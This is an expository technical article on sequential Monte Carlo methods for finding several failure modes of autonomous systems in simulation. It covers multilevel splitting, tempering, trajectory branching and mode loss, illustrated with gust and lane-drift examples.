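# Using sequential Monte Carlo to find diverse failure modes of autonomous systems

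## Why look for many failures rather than the worst one?

Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of statistical methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too awkward to sample directly. It starts with a population of random samples from an easy distribution and moves that population, in stages, towards the hard one. Engineers use it to test autonomous systems, meaning machines such as self-driving vehicles and aircraft collision-avoidance systems that sense their surroundings and act on their own. Here the easy distribution describes ordinary operating conditions, and the hard one describes the conditions under which the system fails. Because the method carries a population and not a single best candidate, one run can return several distinct kinds of failure together with an estimate of how probable failure is. (In papers on verification the initials "SMC" often stand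 for statistical model checking, a different technique that runs many simulations and applies a statistical test to decide whether a system meets its specification.)

Most of this testing happens in simulation, since real-world tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But a simulator is only a substitute for the real system, and *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that failures found in a substitute often do not transfer to the real system.

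### The parts of a simulated test

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). The system under test is whatever the engineers want to evaluate, such as the planning software that steers a truck. The survey treats it as a black box, which means the tester supplies inputs and observes the outcome without analyzing the code or neural network inside. Formal verification uses knowledge of the system's internals and can prove that no failure exists, but it has to consider every possible execution, so it often does not scale to large systems.

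A disturbance x is everything in one simulation that the system does not control, such as weather, sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers. It is usually a sequence with a few numbers for every time step. The simulation draws x from a probability distribution p(x), called the disturbance model. Engineers build this model from expert knowledge or recorded data, and any failure probability they report is relative to it. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) instead used an upper bound on the position error that a truck's sensors may have as p(x), so the collisions they found apply to a sensor specification rather than to any particular sensor.

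The simulation turns x into a trajectory, the record of where everything went. Since x holds all the randomness, the same x always gives the same trajectory. The safety margin m(x) then reduces the trajectory to one number, which falls as danger grows and reaches zero when the system fails. For collision avoidance, testers commonly start from the miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles. For more complex requirements, they write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute how far the trajectory is from breaking it. One rule in the survey requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Researchers call the resulting number robustness, an objective or a cost, and sometimes reverse its sign.

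The choice of margin also determines what counts as a failure. A car that swerves into the system's lane a metre ahead will cause a collision that no controller could avoid. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards any collision in which the other vehicle first broke a safe-distance rule. Warner and colleagues kept such cases but sorted them afterwards. They judged four of the nine collisions in one batch unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner.

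The failure distribution is the disturbance model restricted to the disturbances that cause failure:

p*(x) = p(x) / P if m(x) ≤ 0, and p*(x) = 0 otherwise.

P is the failure probability, the total probability that the disturbance model gives to failing disturbances. Dividing by P makes the restricted distribution add up to one.

A failure mode is a group of related failures. For someone studying a sampler, it is a separate region of high probability in the failure distribution. An engineer is more likely to group failures by a shared defect or by their sequence of events, as Humeniuk and colleagues do with collisions, where one such sequence is a cut-in followed by braking. The two definitions can give different groups, since a single defect may cause failures in two distant regions of x.

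### One gust, two ways to fail

In a simple example, a vehicle meets a single sideways gust whose strength, x, is measured in standard deviations from the average. The disturbance model for x is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Positive values push the vehicle right and negative values push it left. The vehicle leaves its lane if x is above 3 (mode A) or below −3.5 (mode B). A natural safety margin, m(x), is the distance to the nearer threshold, which is the smaller of 3 − x and x + 3.5.

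Mode A has probability 0.00135 and mode B has probability 0.000233. The total is 0.00158, or roughly one gust in 630, with 85% of it in A and 15% in B. The failure distribution therefore consists only of two thin slices at the ends of the bell curve. With a real simulator, the tester doesn't know the thresholds and sees only the value of m(x) for each x already run.

### Finding, sampling and estimating

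Falsification is a search for any one simulation in which the system fails. A gust of 3.2 would do, and so would a gust of −6. Sampling the failure distribution is more demanding: it means producing many failures in the proportions in which they would really occur. Out of 100 samples about 85 should come from A and 15 from B, most of them only just past the thresholds, because stronger gusts are rarer. Estimating the failure probability means putting a number on P. (The survey's own list of three tasks has falsification and estimation but, in place of sampling, the search for the single most likely failure, which here is a gust of 3.)

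Importance sampling uses sampled failures to estimate the failure probability P. The tester draws from a distribution q(x) that favours failures and multiplies each failure by the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) to correct for the favouring. If q were the failure distribution, that ratio would equal P for every sample, and one draw would give P without error. Corso and colleagues point out that nobody can do this exactly, because writing down the failure distribution requires knowing P. Still, it shows why a sampler that closely approximates the failure distribution makes a good estimate much easier to get.

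Estimating P usually produces a set of failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore argues for making estimation the goal, since the tester can pick out individual failures, including the most likely one, from that set. A single failure, however, is not enough to estimate P. A tester who has found only one falsifying gust of 3.2 knows that the vehicle can fail, but not how often it does, or whether gusts from the other side also make it fail.

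### Why an optimiser returns the same failure again

Falsification is usually treated as an optimisation problem. In the most prominent version, according to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), the tester searches for the trajectory with the lowest robustness, which is the worst case. A simple optimiser starts with a disturbance, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the safety margin falls, and repeats.

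If such a search starts at x = 0, it moves right into mode A, because each step in that direction lowers the margin. The margin keeps falling as the gusts get stronger, so the search stops only at the strongest gust the tester permits. That "worst case" may never occur in practice. The search also does not reach mode B, because every route there passes through safer gusts.

Random restarts help somewhat. The margin is highest at x = −0.25, halfway between the thresholds, so a downhill search ends in A from any start above that point and in B from any start below it. About 60% of normally distributed starts lie above it, so about 60% of restarts would end in A, although A accounts for 85% of failures. The proportion of restarts ending in each mode depends on the shape of the margin among safe gusts and is a poor guide to how probable the failures are. With hundreds of dimensions, restarts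 may never find a mode that few starting points lead to.

Testers can also include probability in the objective. One cost function in the survey uses the ordinary margin for safe disturbances and −p(x) for failing ones, so its minimum is the most likely failure. This removes the absurdly strong gusts. But the minimum is a single point, x = 3, so a perfect optimiser would return it every time. The survey recommends algorithms that can escape local minima, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse. The escape is meant to lead to a better minimum, though, and these algorithms still usually return one answer.

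In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured how far this concentration can go. They took 1,000 true failures of a simulated lunar lander from a very long run of plain simulation, and defined coverage as the share of those failures with at least one generated sample close by. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures, made the lander fail in about 91% of its samples, but its coverage was about 3%. The method aims at the most likely failure, not at coverage, but someone who only counted failures would have thought the lander thoroughly explored. Warner and colleagues used the same kind of search on the commercial truck planner and obtained collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes. They too describe this kind of search as prone to mode collapse, where all the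 failures follow one similar pattern.

Large failure counts are misleading even when the search finds some variety, because many of the failures follow the same pattern. After removing near-duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues still had roughly 200 failures for each driving controller, which clustering reduced to about 12 patterns.

Pursuing several objectives at once does not solve the problem either. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, studied Pareto optimisers, which look for solutions where no objective can improve without another getting worse. They argue that with two objectives, say distance to a pedestrian and speed, the failures fill a two-dimensional area, while the optimiser converges on a curve through it. They tested two such optimisers on an industrial valet-parking system and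 a classifier of handwritten digits, and neither covered the failing inputs better than random search. Rewarding novelty and repopulating the search narrowed the gap for one of them by 52.1% on average, but random search still did as well or better. Failures in these tests were common enough to hit by chance (the parking scenario has only three variables), so the result does not justify relying on random search when failures are one in a million.

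This matters because engineers use the failures to understand flaws in the system and fix them in the next iteration, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in its introduction to the subject. Suppose an optimiser returns the gust of 3, and the engineers strengthen the vehicle against gusts from that side until mode A disappears. The failure probability drops nearly sevenfold, from 0.00158 to 0.000233. If the requirement is one failure in 10,000 gusts, the failure probability is still more than twice the limit, and the engineers have no reason to suspect it.

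A cheaper repair could be worse. Suppose the engineers bias the steering so that both thresholds shift by half a unit, to 3.5 and −3. The vehicle now survives a repeat of the gust that prompted the repair, but its failure probability is unchanged because the two failure modes have swapped probabilities.

### Rare failures, many dimensions, separate modes

One alternative to searching for the worst failure is plain Monte Carlo, which simulates ordinary conditions repeatedly and collects whatever failures occur. It finds each failure mode in its true proportion, and it requires only a pass or fail result from each run, not a measure of how close the run came to failure. But when failures are rare, it takes too many runs to find them. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) lists rarity as one of three difficulties in searching for failures,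 along with the dimension of the search space and the separation of failures into modes.

The cost of rarity follows from a short calculation. Run the simulator N times with disturbances from p(x), count the failures, and divide by N to estimate P. Each run is a coin toss that gives a failure with probability P, so the estimate has variance P(1 − P)/N. Take the square root and divide by P to get the relative error e:

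e = √( (1 − P) / (N P) ), and therefore N = (1 − P) / (P e²).

When the failure probability P is small, estimating it with a relative error of e takes about 1/(P e²) runs. N runs produce N times P failures on average, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures for any system. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

In the gust example, estimating P = 0.00158 with a relative error of e = 0.1 takes about N = 63,000 runs. About 100 of those runs fail, but only about 15 of the failures belong to mode B, so the estimate of B's probability has a relative error of about 26%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 430,000 runs. A short campaign can miss B altogether, because after 2,200 runs the tester has a 95% chance of having seen mode A at least once but only about a 40% chance of having seen mode B.

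Running this many simulations is easy with a one-line formula but slow with a detailed simulator. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 plain Monte Carlo episodes on the truck planner, which took 26 hours, and saw no collision. At that pace, 63,000 runs would take about five weeks. Seeing no collision in 2,000 runs is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, since the vehicle in the gust example would get through that many without a failure about 4% of the time. The lunar lander is a much harder case because its failure probability is near 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Delecki and colleagues needed two billion simulations to collect their true failures, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

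The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so plain Monte Carlo is as slow with one disturbance variable as with a thousand, provided P is the same. More dimensions make the problem harder for methods that try to be faster, because they have to learn where in the space the failures lie. In the 2024 experiments, a driving problem had 96 dimensions (four error values at each of 24 time steps), the lander had 400, and a ground-collision autopilot for the F-16 fighter had 1,200. Even a grid with only two values per dimension would need about 8 × 10²⁸ simulations for the driving problem.

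A method that has found some failures can still miss other modes. The natural way to find more failures is to make small changes to known ones, but small changes to a gust of 3.1 give other gusts in mode A. Reaching mode B means crossing 6.5 units of safe gusts, where the failure distribution is zero. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer use a similar toy problem, a normal distribution in which values beyond 5 on either side count as failures. They note that a single chain of small random changes may sample only one of the two tails. They address this by running many chains from different starting points, with more chains for more dimensions and more modes, but a tester rarely knows in advance how many modes there are.

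## How does sequential Monte Carlo steer simulations towards failure?

Sequential Monte Carlo does not have to cross the safe gusts between mode A and mode B, because it starts on both sides at once. Its first particles are ordinary gusts, some to the right and some to the left, and the method moves each group outwards. (A particle is one member of the population, here one disturbance x and the simulation it produces.)

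The method replaces the single hard target with a sequence of distributions π₀, π₁, …, πₙ. The sequence starts at the disturbance model p(x) and ends at the failure distribution, and neighbouring distributions differ only a little. Del Moral and Doucet (2002), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, set out the general algorithm. For failure testing it works like this:

1. Draw N disturbances from p(x), run the simulator on each and record the safety margins.
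2. Give every particle the weight πₜ(x)/πₜ₋₁(x), which is high where the next distribution puts more probability than the current one.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the population, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This copies particles with high weight and drops most of those with low weight. Afterwards all weights are equal again.
4. Apply Markov chain Monte Carlo moves, which are small random changes that separate the copies from one another.
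5. Go back to step 2 with the next distribution, and stop after πₙ.

Steps 1 and 2 alone are importance sampling, and a single jump from p(x) to the failure distribution usually wouldn't work. Only one or two in 1,000 ordinary gusts cause a failure, and those would carry all the weight. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Dai, Heng and colleagues, 2020) describes the intermediate distributions as bridges that keep each jump short. Without resampling, the weights would multiply from stage to stage until a few particles dominated. Del Moral and Doucet warn that the method collapses without it when there are many stages.

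The moves are needed because resampling only copies existing particles. Each move proposes a changed disturbance x′ for a particle at x. If the change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the particle moves to x′ with probability min(1, πₜ(x′)/πₜ(x)) and otherwise stays at x. Under this rule, particles distributed according to πₜ before a move are still distributed that way afterwards. Moves take most of the computing time because the tester must run the simulator to find the margin at x′. However, the N particles can move in parallel, while the steps of a single long chain must run in sequence.

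### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting builds the sequence from thresholds on the safety margin, L₁ > L₂ > … > Lₙ = 0. (Engineers often call it subset simulation.) Each intermediate distribution is the disturbance model restricted to margins at or below one level:

πₖ(x) ∝ p(x) if m(x) ≤ Lₖ, and πₖ(x) = 0 otherwise.

A particle then survives if its margin is at or below the next level, and otherwise gets weight zero and is removed. The moves are also simpler, since a proposal need only pass the usual test on p(x′)/p(x) and have a margin at or below the current level. The test on p needs no simulation, so it makes sense to do it first and run the simulator only on proposals that pass.

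Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use this scheme for driving software. It rests on writing the failure probability as a product:

P = Pr(m ≤ L₁) × Pr(m ≤ L₂ | m ≤ L₁) × … × Pr(m ≤ 0 | m ≤ Lₙ₋₁).

Every factor is the chance of reaching the next level from the one before. If the levels are close together, none of these chances is small, and the population gives a direct estimate of each. With Sₖ survivors at level k, the estimate of P is the product of the surviving fractions:

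P̂ = (S₁/N) × (S₂/N) × … × (Sₙ/N).

### The gust example with 1,000 particles

In the gust example, the margin is the smaller of 3 − x and x + 3.5. Suppose the tester chooses levels of 1.5, 0.7 and 0. The table shows the expected number of survivors at each level, rounded, with the population restored to 1,000 before each new level.

| Level | Gusts that survive | Surviving fraction | Survivors on A's side | Survivors on B's side | B's share |
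|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | above 1.5 or below −2 | 0.0896 | 67 | 23 | 25% |
| 0.7 | above 2.3 or below −2.8 | 0.148 | 120 | 29 | 19% |
| 0 | above 3 or below −3.5 | 0.119 | 102 | 18 | 15% |

The product of the fractions is 0.0896 × 0.148 × 0.119 = 0.00158, which is the true failure probability. The share on B's side falls from stage to stage, as it should. B's threshold is always half a unit further out than A's, and the further out one goes on a bell curve, the larger the factor by which an extra half unit reduces the tail probability. By the last level the split between A and B is 85 to 15, as in the failure distribution.

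One suitable move is to propose x′ = 0.9x + 0.436z, where z is a fresh standard normal number. This proposal preserves the normal distribution, so it is accepted whenever the margin of x′ is within the level. For a gust of 2.4 at the stage where the level is 0.7, the proposal is centred on 2.16 and must land above 2.3 to be accepted, which happens about 37% of the time. A proposal below −2.8 would also be accepted, but it would require z to be below −11, which in practice never happens. B's share therefore depends on the particles that started on the left and their descendants. If chance removes all of them at some stage, later moves will not find B again in practice.

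What does the tester gain over plain Monte Carlo? The relative error of each surviving fraction follows from the same coin-toss formula as before. If the moves turned the copies into fresh, independent samples, the squared errors would simply add up:

e² ≈ (1 − p₁)/(N p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(N p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)/(N pₙ),

where pₖ is the true chance of reaching level k from the level before. For the three levels above and N = 1,000, the result is an error of about 15%. With ten moves per particle after each of the first two levels, the run costs 1,000 + 20,000 = 21,000 simulations. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 27,000 for the same accuracy, so for a failure as common as one in 630 the whole apparatus is hardly worth the trouble.

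Splitting's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. Norden and colleagues note that the relative variance of splitting grows with log(1/P), where P is the failure probability, whereas that of plain Monte Carlo grows with 1/P. The lunar lander's failure probability is near 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. If each level kept a tenth of the particles, about 5,500 particles and seven levels would estimate it with a 10% error. With ten moves per particle at each stage, that takes roughly 330,000 simulations, compared with 180 million for plain Monte Carlo. Ten moves may well be too few in the lander's 400 dimensions, but splitting would still need fewer simulations than plain Monte Carlo with a hundred times as many moves.

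### Why the product is right on average

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many independent repetitions of the whole run equals the true value. The product does not obviously have this property. The particles share ancestors, so the surviving fractions depend on each other, and a product of dependent estimates can be badly biased.

With levels fixed in advance, a cancellation rescues it. Take any function f(x) of the disturbance. After the first level, resampling picks each of the S₁ survivors with probability 1/S₁, so the expected average of f over the new population is the sum of f over the survivors divided by S₁. Multiplying by the first factor of the estimate, S₁/N, removes S₁ and leaves

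(1/N) × (sum of f over the survivors).

The original particles were exact draws from p(x), so the mean of this expression is Pr(m ≤ L₁) times the average of f under π₁. The new population's average of f, multiplied by S₁/N, is therefore an unbiased estimate of that product for any f. The moves preserve π₁, so the estimate remains unbiased after them. The same argument applies at each later level, and setting f = 1 at the last level gives P.

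The argument requires the expected number of copies of a particle to be proportional to its weight, a condition that Del Moral and Doucet also state. It also requires the tester to include runs in which no particle reaches some level. Those runs give an estimate of 0, and discarding them as broken makes the average too high. The argument does not require a large population or good moves. Moves that explore slowly make the estimates vary more, but their expected value is still P.

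Even if the method is unbiased, a single run may give a poor estimate of P. Most runs could miss a failure mode and underestimate P, while a few overestimate it by enough to balance this out on average.

### Choosing the levels during the run

The tester rarely knows where to put the levels, and if a level is too strict, few or no particles survive it. Adaptive multilevel splitting therefore sets each level from the current population. In Norden and colleagues' version, the program sorts the particles by margin and discards the safest ones, which make up a fixed fraction δ of the population. The new level is the margin of the most dangerous discarded particle. The program then replaces the discarded particles with copies of the remaining ones and applies the moves only to those copies. When the next level would fall below the failure threshold, the program uses the threshold instead and counts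 the failures.

With δ = 0.9 in the gust example, the first two levels would be about 1.55 and 0.6, and about 16% of the particles would fail at the last stage. A smaller δ makes each fraction easier to estimate, but it adds stages and lets fewer simulations run in parallel.

Equal fractions also help to reduce the statistical error. *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* (Cérou, del Moral and colleagues, 2012) analyses the variance of ordinary splitting and derives an adaptive version that has the lowest possible variance in an idealised limit. This fits the error formula above, where the sum for a given P and number of levels is smallest when all the pₖ are equal. In the gust example, though, perfectly equal fractions would reduce the error only from 15.3% to 15.1%. The exact placement of the levels matters little as long as no fraction is tiny. Choosing the levels adaptively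 doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) proves for the one-dimensional case that the adaptive estimate has the same variance as one with fixed levels when the population is large.

Unbiasedness needs more care, because the program sets the level using the same particles it then counts. Suppose s of the N particles lie strictly below the new level, and let F be the true probability of lying below it. The rest of the run estimates P/F, so on average the whole estimate equals (s/N) × P × (the mean of 1/F). For independent draws, the mean of 1/F is exactly N/s, so the result is P. The stage at which the level reaches zero needs a separate check, but the estimate is still unbiased. If the program mistakenly counts the particle that sits on the level as a survivor, the estimate rises by a factor of (s + 1)/s at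 each stage, or about 1% per stage with 100 survivors.

Norden and colleagues describe their adaptive version as unbiased. This is exactly true only if a fresh, independent draw from below the level replaces each discarded particle. Markov chain moves only approximate such draws, so some bias can remain, although it shrinks as the number of particles grows. A tester who wants an exactly unbiased estimate can choose the levels with an adaptive pilot run, then fix them and start again with new particles.

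### Tempering

The splitting distributions have a hard edge, with one side of the level allowed and the other forbidden. Tempering uses a smooth preference for low margins and strengthens it gradually. Johansen, Del Moral and Doucet, in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Rare Events*, use an S-shaped curve, which in terms of the safety margin becomes

πₜ(x) ∝ p(x) gₜ(x), with gₜ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(αₜ m(x))).

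The number αₜ sets the strength of the preference. At αₜ = 0, g is ½ everywhere, so πₜ is the disturbance model. As αₜ grows, g approaches 1 for failures and 0 for safe disturbances, so πₜ approaches the failure distribution.

The intermediate distributions need a smooth approximation of the boundary between safe disturbances and failures. Del Moral and Doucet give a different, general-purpose method that multiplies powers of the starting and final distributions, p(x)¹⁻ᵞ π(x)ᵞ, and raises γ from 0 to 1. This does not work directly here because the failure distribution is zero for every safe disturbance. Zero to any positive power is still zero, so the first step would already exclude everything except failures.

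If α goes from 0 to 2 in the gust example, a gust of 2, which has a margin of 1, gets about 48 times the weight of no gust, which has a margin of 3. Splitting at level 1.5 would have kept the gust of 2 and removed the case with no gust. At α = 2 the distribution has two humps, centred near 1.8 and −1.9, and the left one holds a little over a quarter of the probability. As α rises further, both humps move out to the failure thresholds.

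The probability estimate is again a product, with average weights in place of surviving fractions. Let cₜ be the average of gₜ(x)/gₜ₋₁(x) over the particles at stage t, with resampling at every stage. Then

P̂ = ½ × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ × (average over the final particles of 1/gₙ(x) for failures and 0 for the rest).

The formula includes the ½ because g starts at ½. The last factor removes the near misses remaining in the population and corrects for g still giving some failures slightly more weight than others. If g is a hard threshold instead of a curve, every weight is 0 or 1, their average is the surviving fraction, and the formula becomes the one for splitting (without the ½). The argument for unbiasedness also carries over, provided the values of α are fixed in advance. Johansen and colleagues estimate the same constant differently, by integrating an average over the whole range of α.

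To judge how large a step in α the population can bear, testers use the effective sample size. If W₁, …, W_N are the weights, scaled to add up to one, it is

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W_N²).

The effective sample size extends the idea of counting survivors to particles with unequal weights. If 90 of 1,000 particles share the weight equally and the other 910 have none, the effective sample size is 90. If one particle holds half the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, it is only about 4.

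Johansen and colleagues raise α on a fixed schedule and resample whenever the effective sample size falls below about half of N. A common alternative is to choose α during the run so that the effective sample size of the new weights is exactly N/2. This requires no new simulations, because the program already has every particle's margin and can try values of α until one fits. However, as with adaptive levels, the exact unbiasedness argument no longer applies. Johansen and colleagues also point out that the effective sample size is misleading when the particles do not cover the target distribution. For example, a thousand equally weighted gusts have an effective sample size of 1,000 even if they are all in mode A.

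### Branching a simulation partway through

So far, each new particle has required a complete new simulation. When the disturbances occur over time, the program can instead copy a simulation at the moment it crosses a level and re-run only the rest, drawing new disturbances at random from the disturbance model. The copies keep the past that brought the simulation close to danger, but the new disturbances make them differ from then on, so no Markov chain moves are needed to separate them.

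In a simple example, a car starts 10 cm from the centre of its lane and drifts sideways in steps of 10 cm. Each step takes it further out with probability ¼ or back towards the centre with probability ¾. The episode ends safely when the car reaches the centre and in failure when it is 1 m out. The probability of failure is 2/59,048, about one in 30,000.

With levels at 20 cm, 30 cm and so on up to 1 m, the tester starts 1,000 episodes and expects 250 to reach 20 cm. The program restarts 1,000 copies from there, and about 308 of them reach 30 cm before the car gets back to the centre. At later levels the fraction rises towards one third. The product of the nine fractions estimates the probability of reaching 1 m with a relative error of about 14%, using 9,000 partial simulations. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 million episodes for the same error. The method works better in this example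 than it would in a real simulator, because here all cars at the same level are in the same state. In a real simulator they differ in speed, heading and surroundings, and some are much more likely to fail than others.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that this variant stays unbiased even when the program picks the levels during the run. Their main application is molecular dynamics, where the rare event is a jump from one stable arrangement of atoms to another. The proof holds for any number of trajectories, any minimum number discarded per stage and any function that measures progress towards the event, so the estimate is right on average even if the tester's safety margin is an imperfect measure of progress. Earlier proofs assumed an ideal measure, the probability of failure from the present state,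 which is roughly what the tester is trying to estimate. The theorem covers trajectories that branch, but not the adaptive version with Markov chain moves.

It also depends on careful handling of ties. In the drift example, about 750 of the first 1,000 cars never get beyond 10 cm. A program set to discard the lowest 500 must discard all 750 and record a surviving fraction of 0.25. If it stopped at 500, it would keep 250 trajectories that never passed the level and so have no point to branch from. Bréhier and colleagues show that such details have a large influence on the estimates. A badly chosen measure of progress increases the variance. In their experiments, every version was unbiased, but confidence intervals from different measures sometimes did not overlap when the number of runs was small.

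Branching requires more of the simulator than the other methods do. The tester must be able to save its complete state, restart it from there and supply new randomness. If the simulator can't save its state but always gives the same trajectory for the same x, the program can replay the disturbances up to the crossing and draw new ones afterwards, but it must simulate the first part again. The randomness also has to enter over the course of the simulation, not all at once. The earlier example has only a single gust, so there is nothing to re-run, and if the simulation fixes the other driver's temperament at the start, branching cannot change it later.

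### From radiation shields to air traffic

The idea predates these applications. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 as a way to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. Few simulated particles reach the far side, so the program copies those that get deep into the material. A second line of development began in signal processing with particle filters, which track a hidden state as new measurements come in. According to Dai and colleagues, statisticians generalised these filters in the early 2000s into samplers for almost any distribution.

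Del Moral and Garnier (2005), in *Genealogical Particle Analysis of Rare Events*, brought the approach to engineering systems whose simulation code is too complicated to modify. Their example is an optical fibre that distorts a signal until the transmission fails. Their program runs the original simulator and pauses it at set times, perhaps 10 to 100 times per run, to copy the promising simulations and drop the others. The user supplies only a weight function, whereas importance sampling would require them to guess in advance which inputs favour failure. The ancestry of the simulations that fail shows the typical chain of events leading to failure.

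Johansen and colleagues object that after enough rounds of copying as time advances, most of the surviving trajectories descend from a few ancestors and share the same beginning. They also argue that some rare events come from one large shock rather than a gradual build-up, which leaves little early progress to reward. Their tempering method therefore changes whole trajectories.

They compared the two methods on the sum of 15 normal random steps, whose exact distribution is known. For the chance that the sum exceeds 30, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, Del Moral and Garnier's method failed to reach the event in nine of ten runs with 1,000 particles and in five of ten with 20,000. Tempering succeeded with 100 particles, and the average logarithm of its estimates was −33.08, against a true value of −33.00. But tempering took more computation than its particle count suggests. The 100 particles passed through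 3,500 intermediate distributions, for a total of 350,000 updates, and each update involved comparing 25 candidate changes. That much computation is practical for a sum of 15 numbers but probably not for a detailed driving simulator.

Air traffic was an early safety application. Blom, Krystul and colleagues (2006), in *Free flight collision risk estimation by sequential Monte Carlo simulation*, studied "free flight", a proposed way of operating in which aircraft are responsible for keeping their distance from each other. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) then studied a harder case in which two aircraft start about 250 km apart and fly head-on at the same height. They defined eight levels, the early ones requiring a predicted conflict some minutes ahead. The fourth level requires the aircraft actually to be within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other, and the eighth is a collision.

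The branching method that had worked in other scenarios typically found nothing from the fourth level onwards. Nearly all the risk came from episodes in which the global communication system was down, and levels based on distance do not capture this rare switch. Blom and colleagues made such switches more frequent in the simulation, adjusted the weights to correct for the change, and kept a separate group of particles for each combination of working and failed systems. Ten runs with 20,000 particles each then gave a collision probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard deviation of 0.08 × 10⁻⁷.

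Among the first four runs, the fraction at the fifth level varied between 0.118 and 0.233, while the product of the fractions stayed between 1.76 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.96 × 10⁻⁷. A high fraction at one level tends to be offset by a low one at another, so a single fraction can look unstable even when the final estimate is sound. Making the relevant equipment 100 times more reliable, as a check, lowered the estimated probability 100-fold.

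Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) have since used the same family of methods for drones and urban air mobility. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) applies these methods to automated cars that share a three-lane road with human drivers.

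## When does the sampler lose a failure mode?

Mode loss occurs when every particle in one failure mode disappears before the run ends. In the run with 1,000 gusts, chance could have removed every particle on mode B's side. The resulting error in the probability estimate ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 100, but the tester's list of failures always lacks a mode.

### Few particles and fewer ancestors

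The sampler can lose a mode when the population is too small. The first level leaves an average of about 23 particles in B when the population is 1,000, but only 2.3 when it is 100, and about one in ten runs with 100 particles leaves none there.

Resampling can also remove a mode that starts with plenty of particles. Suppose two equally probable modes hold 50 particles each and all the weights are equal. Drawing 100 particles with replacement gives each mode 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the split is 57 to 43 and the moves cannot cross between the modes, the expected split in the next round is also 57 to 43, not 50 to 50. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. With N particles, one of the two modes disappears after about 1.4N rounds on average.

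Splitting drifts faster because only the survivors leave descendants. If a tenth of the particles survive each level, 100 particles drift like 10, and one of the modes disappears after roughly 14 levels. Testers can slow the drift by using more particles, by resampling only when the weights have become uneven, or by using residual resampling, which gives each particle the whole-number part of its expected number of copies and leaves only the remainder to chance.

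*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) reports a test in which subset simulation missed at least one of four failure modes in 41 of 50 runs. The test has two standard normal disturbances and the margin 15 − |x₁x₂|, which gives four identical failure modes, one in each quadrant. Each run used 500 samples per level and kept a tenth of them. Of the 41 runs that missed a mode, 29 found three modes, 11 found two and one found only one. Because the modes are symmetric, chance alone decided which ones survived.

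A run that has lost half the failure modes can still give a good estimate of the failure probability. Breitung expected the missing modes to make the estimate too low, but Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, did not find this in 10,000 runs on almost the same problem (12 in place of 15). With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ that they obtained from 10⁸ plain simulations. The modes are identical, so the same fraction of particles survives in each quadrant, and the overall fraction is the same whether the particles occupy two quadrants or all four.

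Drift would do little harm if the moves could cross between modes, because they would bring particles back to a mode that had lost them. A proposal that flips the sign of a gust could make such moves, but the tester would have to know beforehand that failures come in mirrored pairs.

### A margin that stays flat until failure

Everything so far assumes that dangerous gusts have lower margins than harmless ones. In a modified version of the gust example, this is true only on the right. The margin is still 3 − x for positive gusts, but it stays at 3 for every x between −3.5 and 0 and drops to zero below −3.5. The failures are the same as before. A real system might behave like this if a camera works normally up to a certain amount of glare and then loses sight of a pedestrian altogether.

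The first level, at 1.5, used to keep every gust below −2. It now keeps only gusts below −3.5, which are failures already. The probability that none of the 1,000 original particles lies there is

(1 − 0.000233)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Local moves do not reach B from the other side, so 79% of runs never contain mode B, and these runs report about 0.00135, the probability of mode A alone. The estimate is still unbiased, so the other 21% have to make up the difference. Their average is

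(0.00158 − 0.79 × 0.00135) / 0.21 ≈ 0.0025.

Most of these runs begin with a single particle in B. That particle represents a probability of one thousandth, more than four times B's true probability, so the estimated failure probability is about 0.00235 and B's estimated share of failures is 43% instead of 15%. Although the estimates are correct on average, each one is therefore either 15% too low or at least 48% too high, apart from ordinary chance error in A's part.

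Thirteen independent runs have a 95% chance of including B at least once, but the tester cannot know that thirteen is enough without knowing B's probability. If B were ten times rarer, the tester would need 130. Agreement between runs does not show that the tester has done enough of them, because five runs all miss B 31% of the time, and their estimates would then all be about 0.00135.

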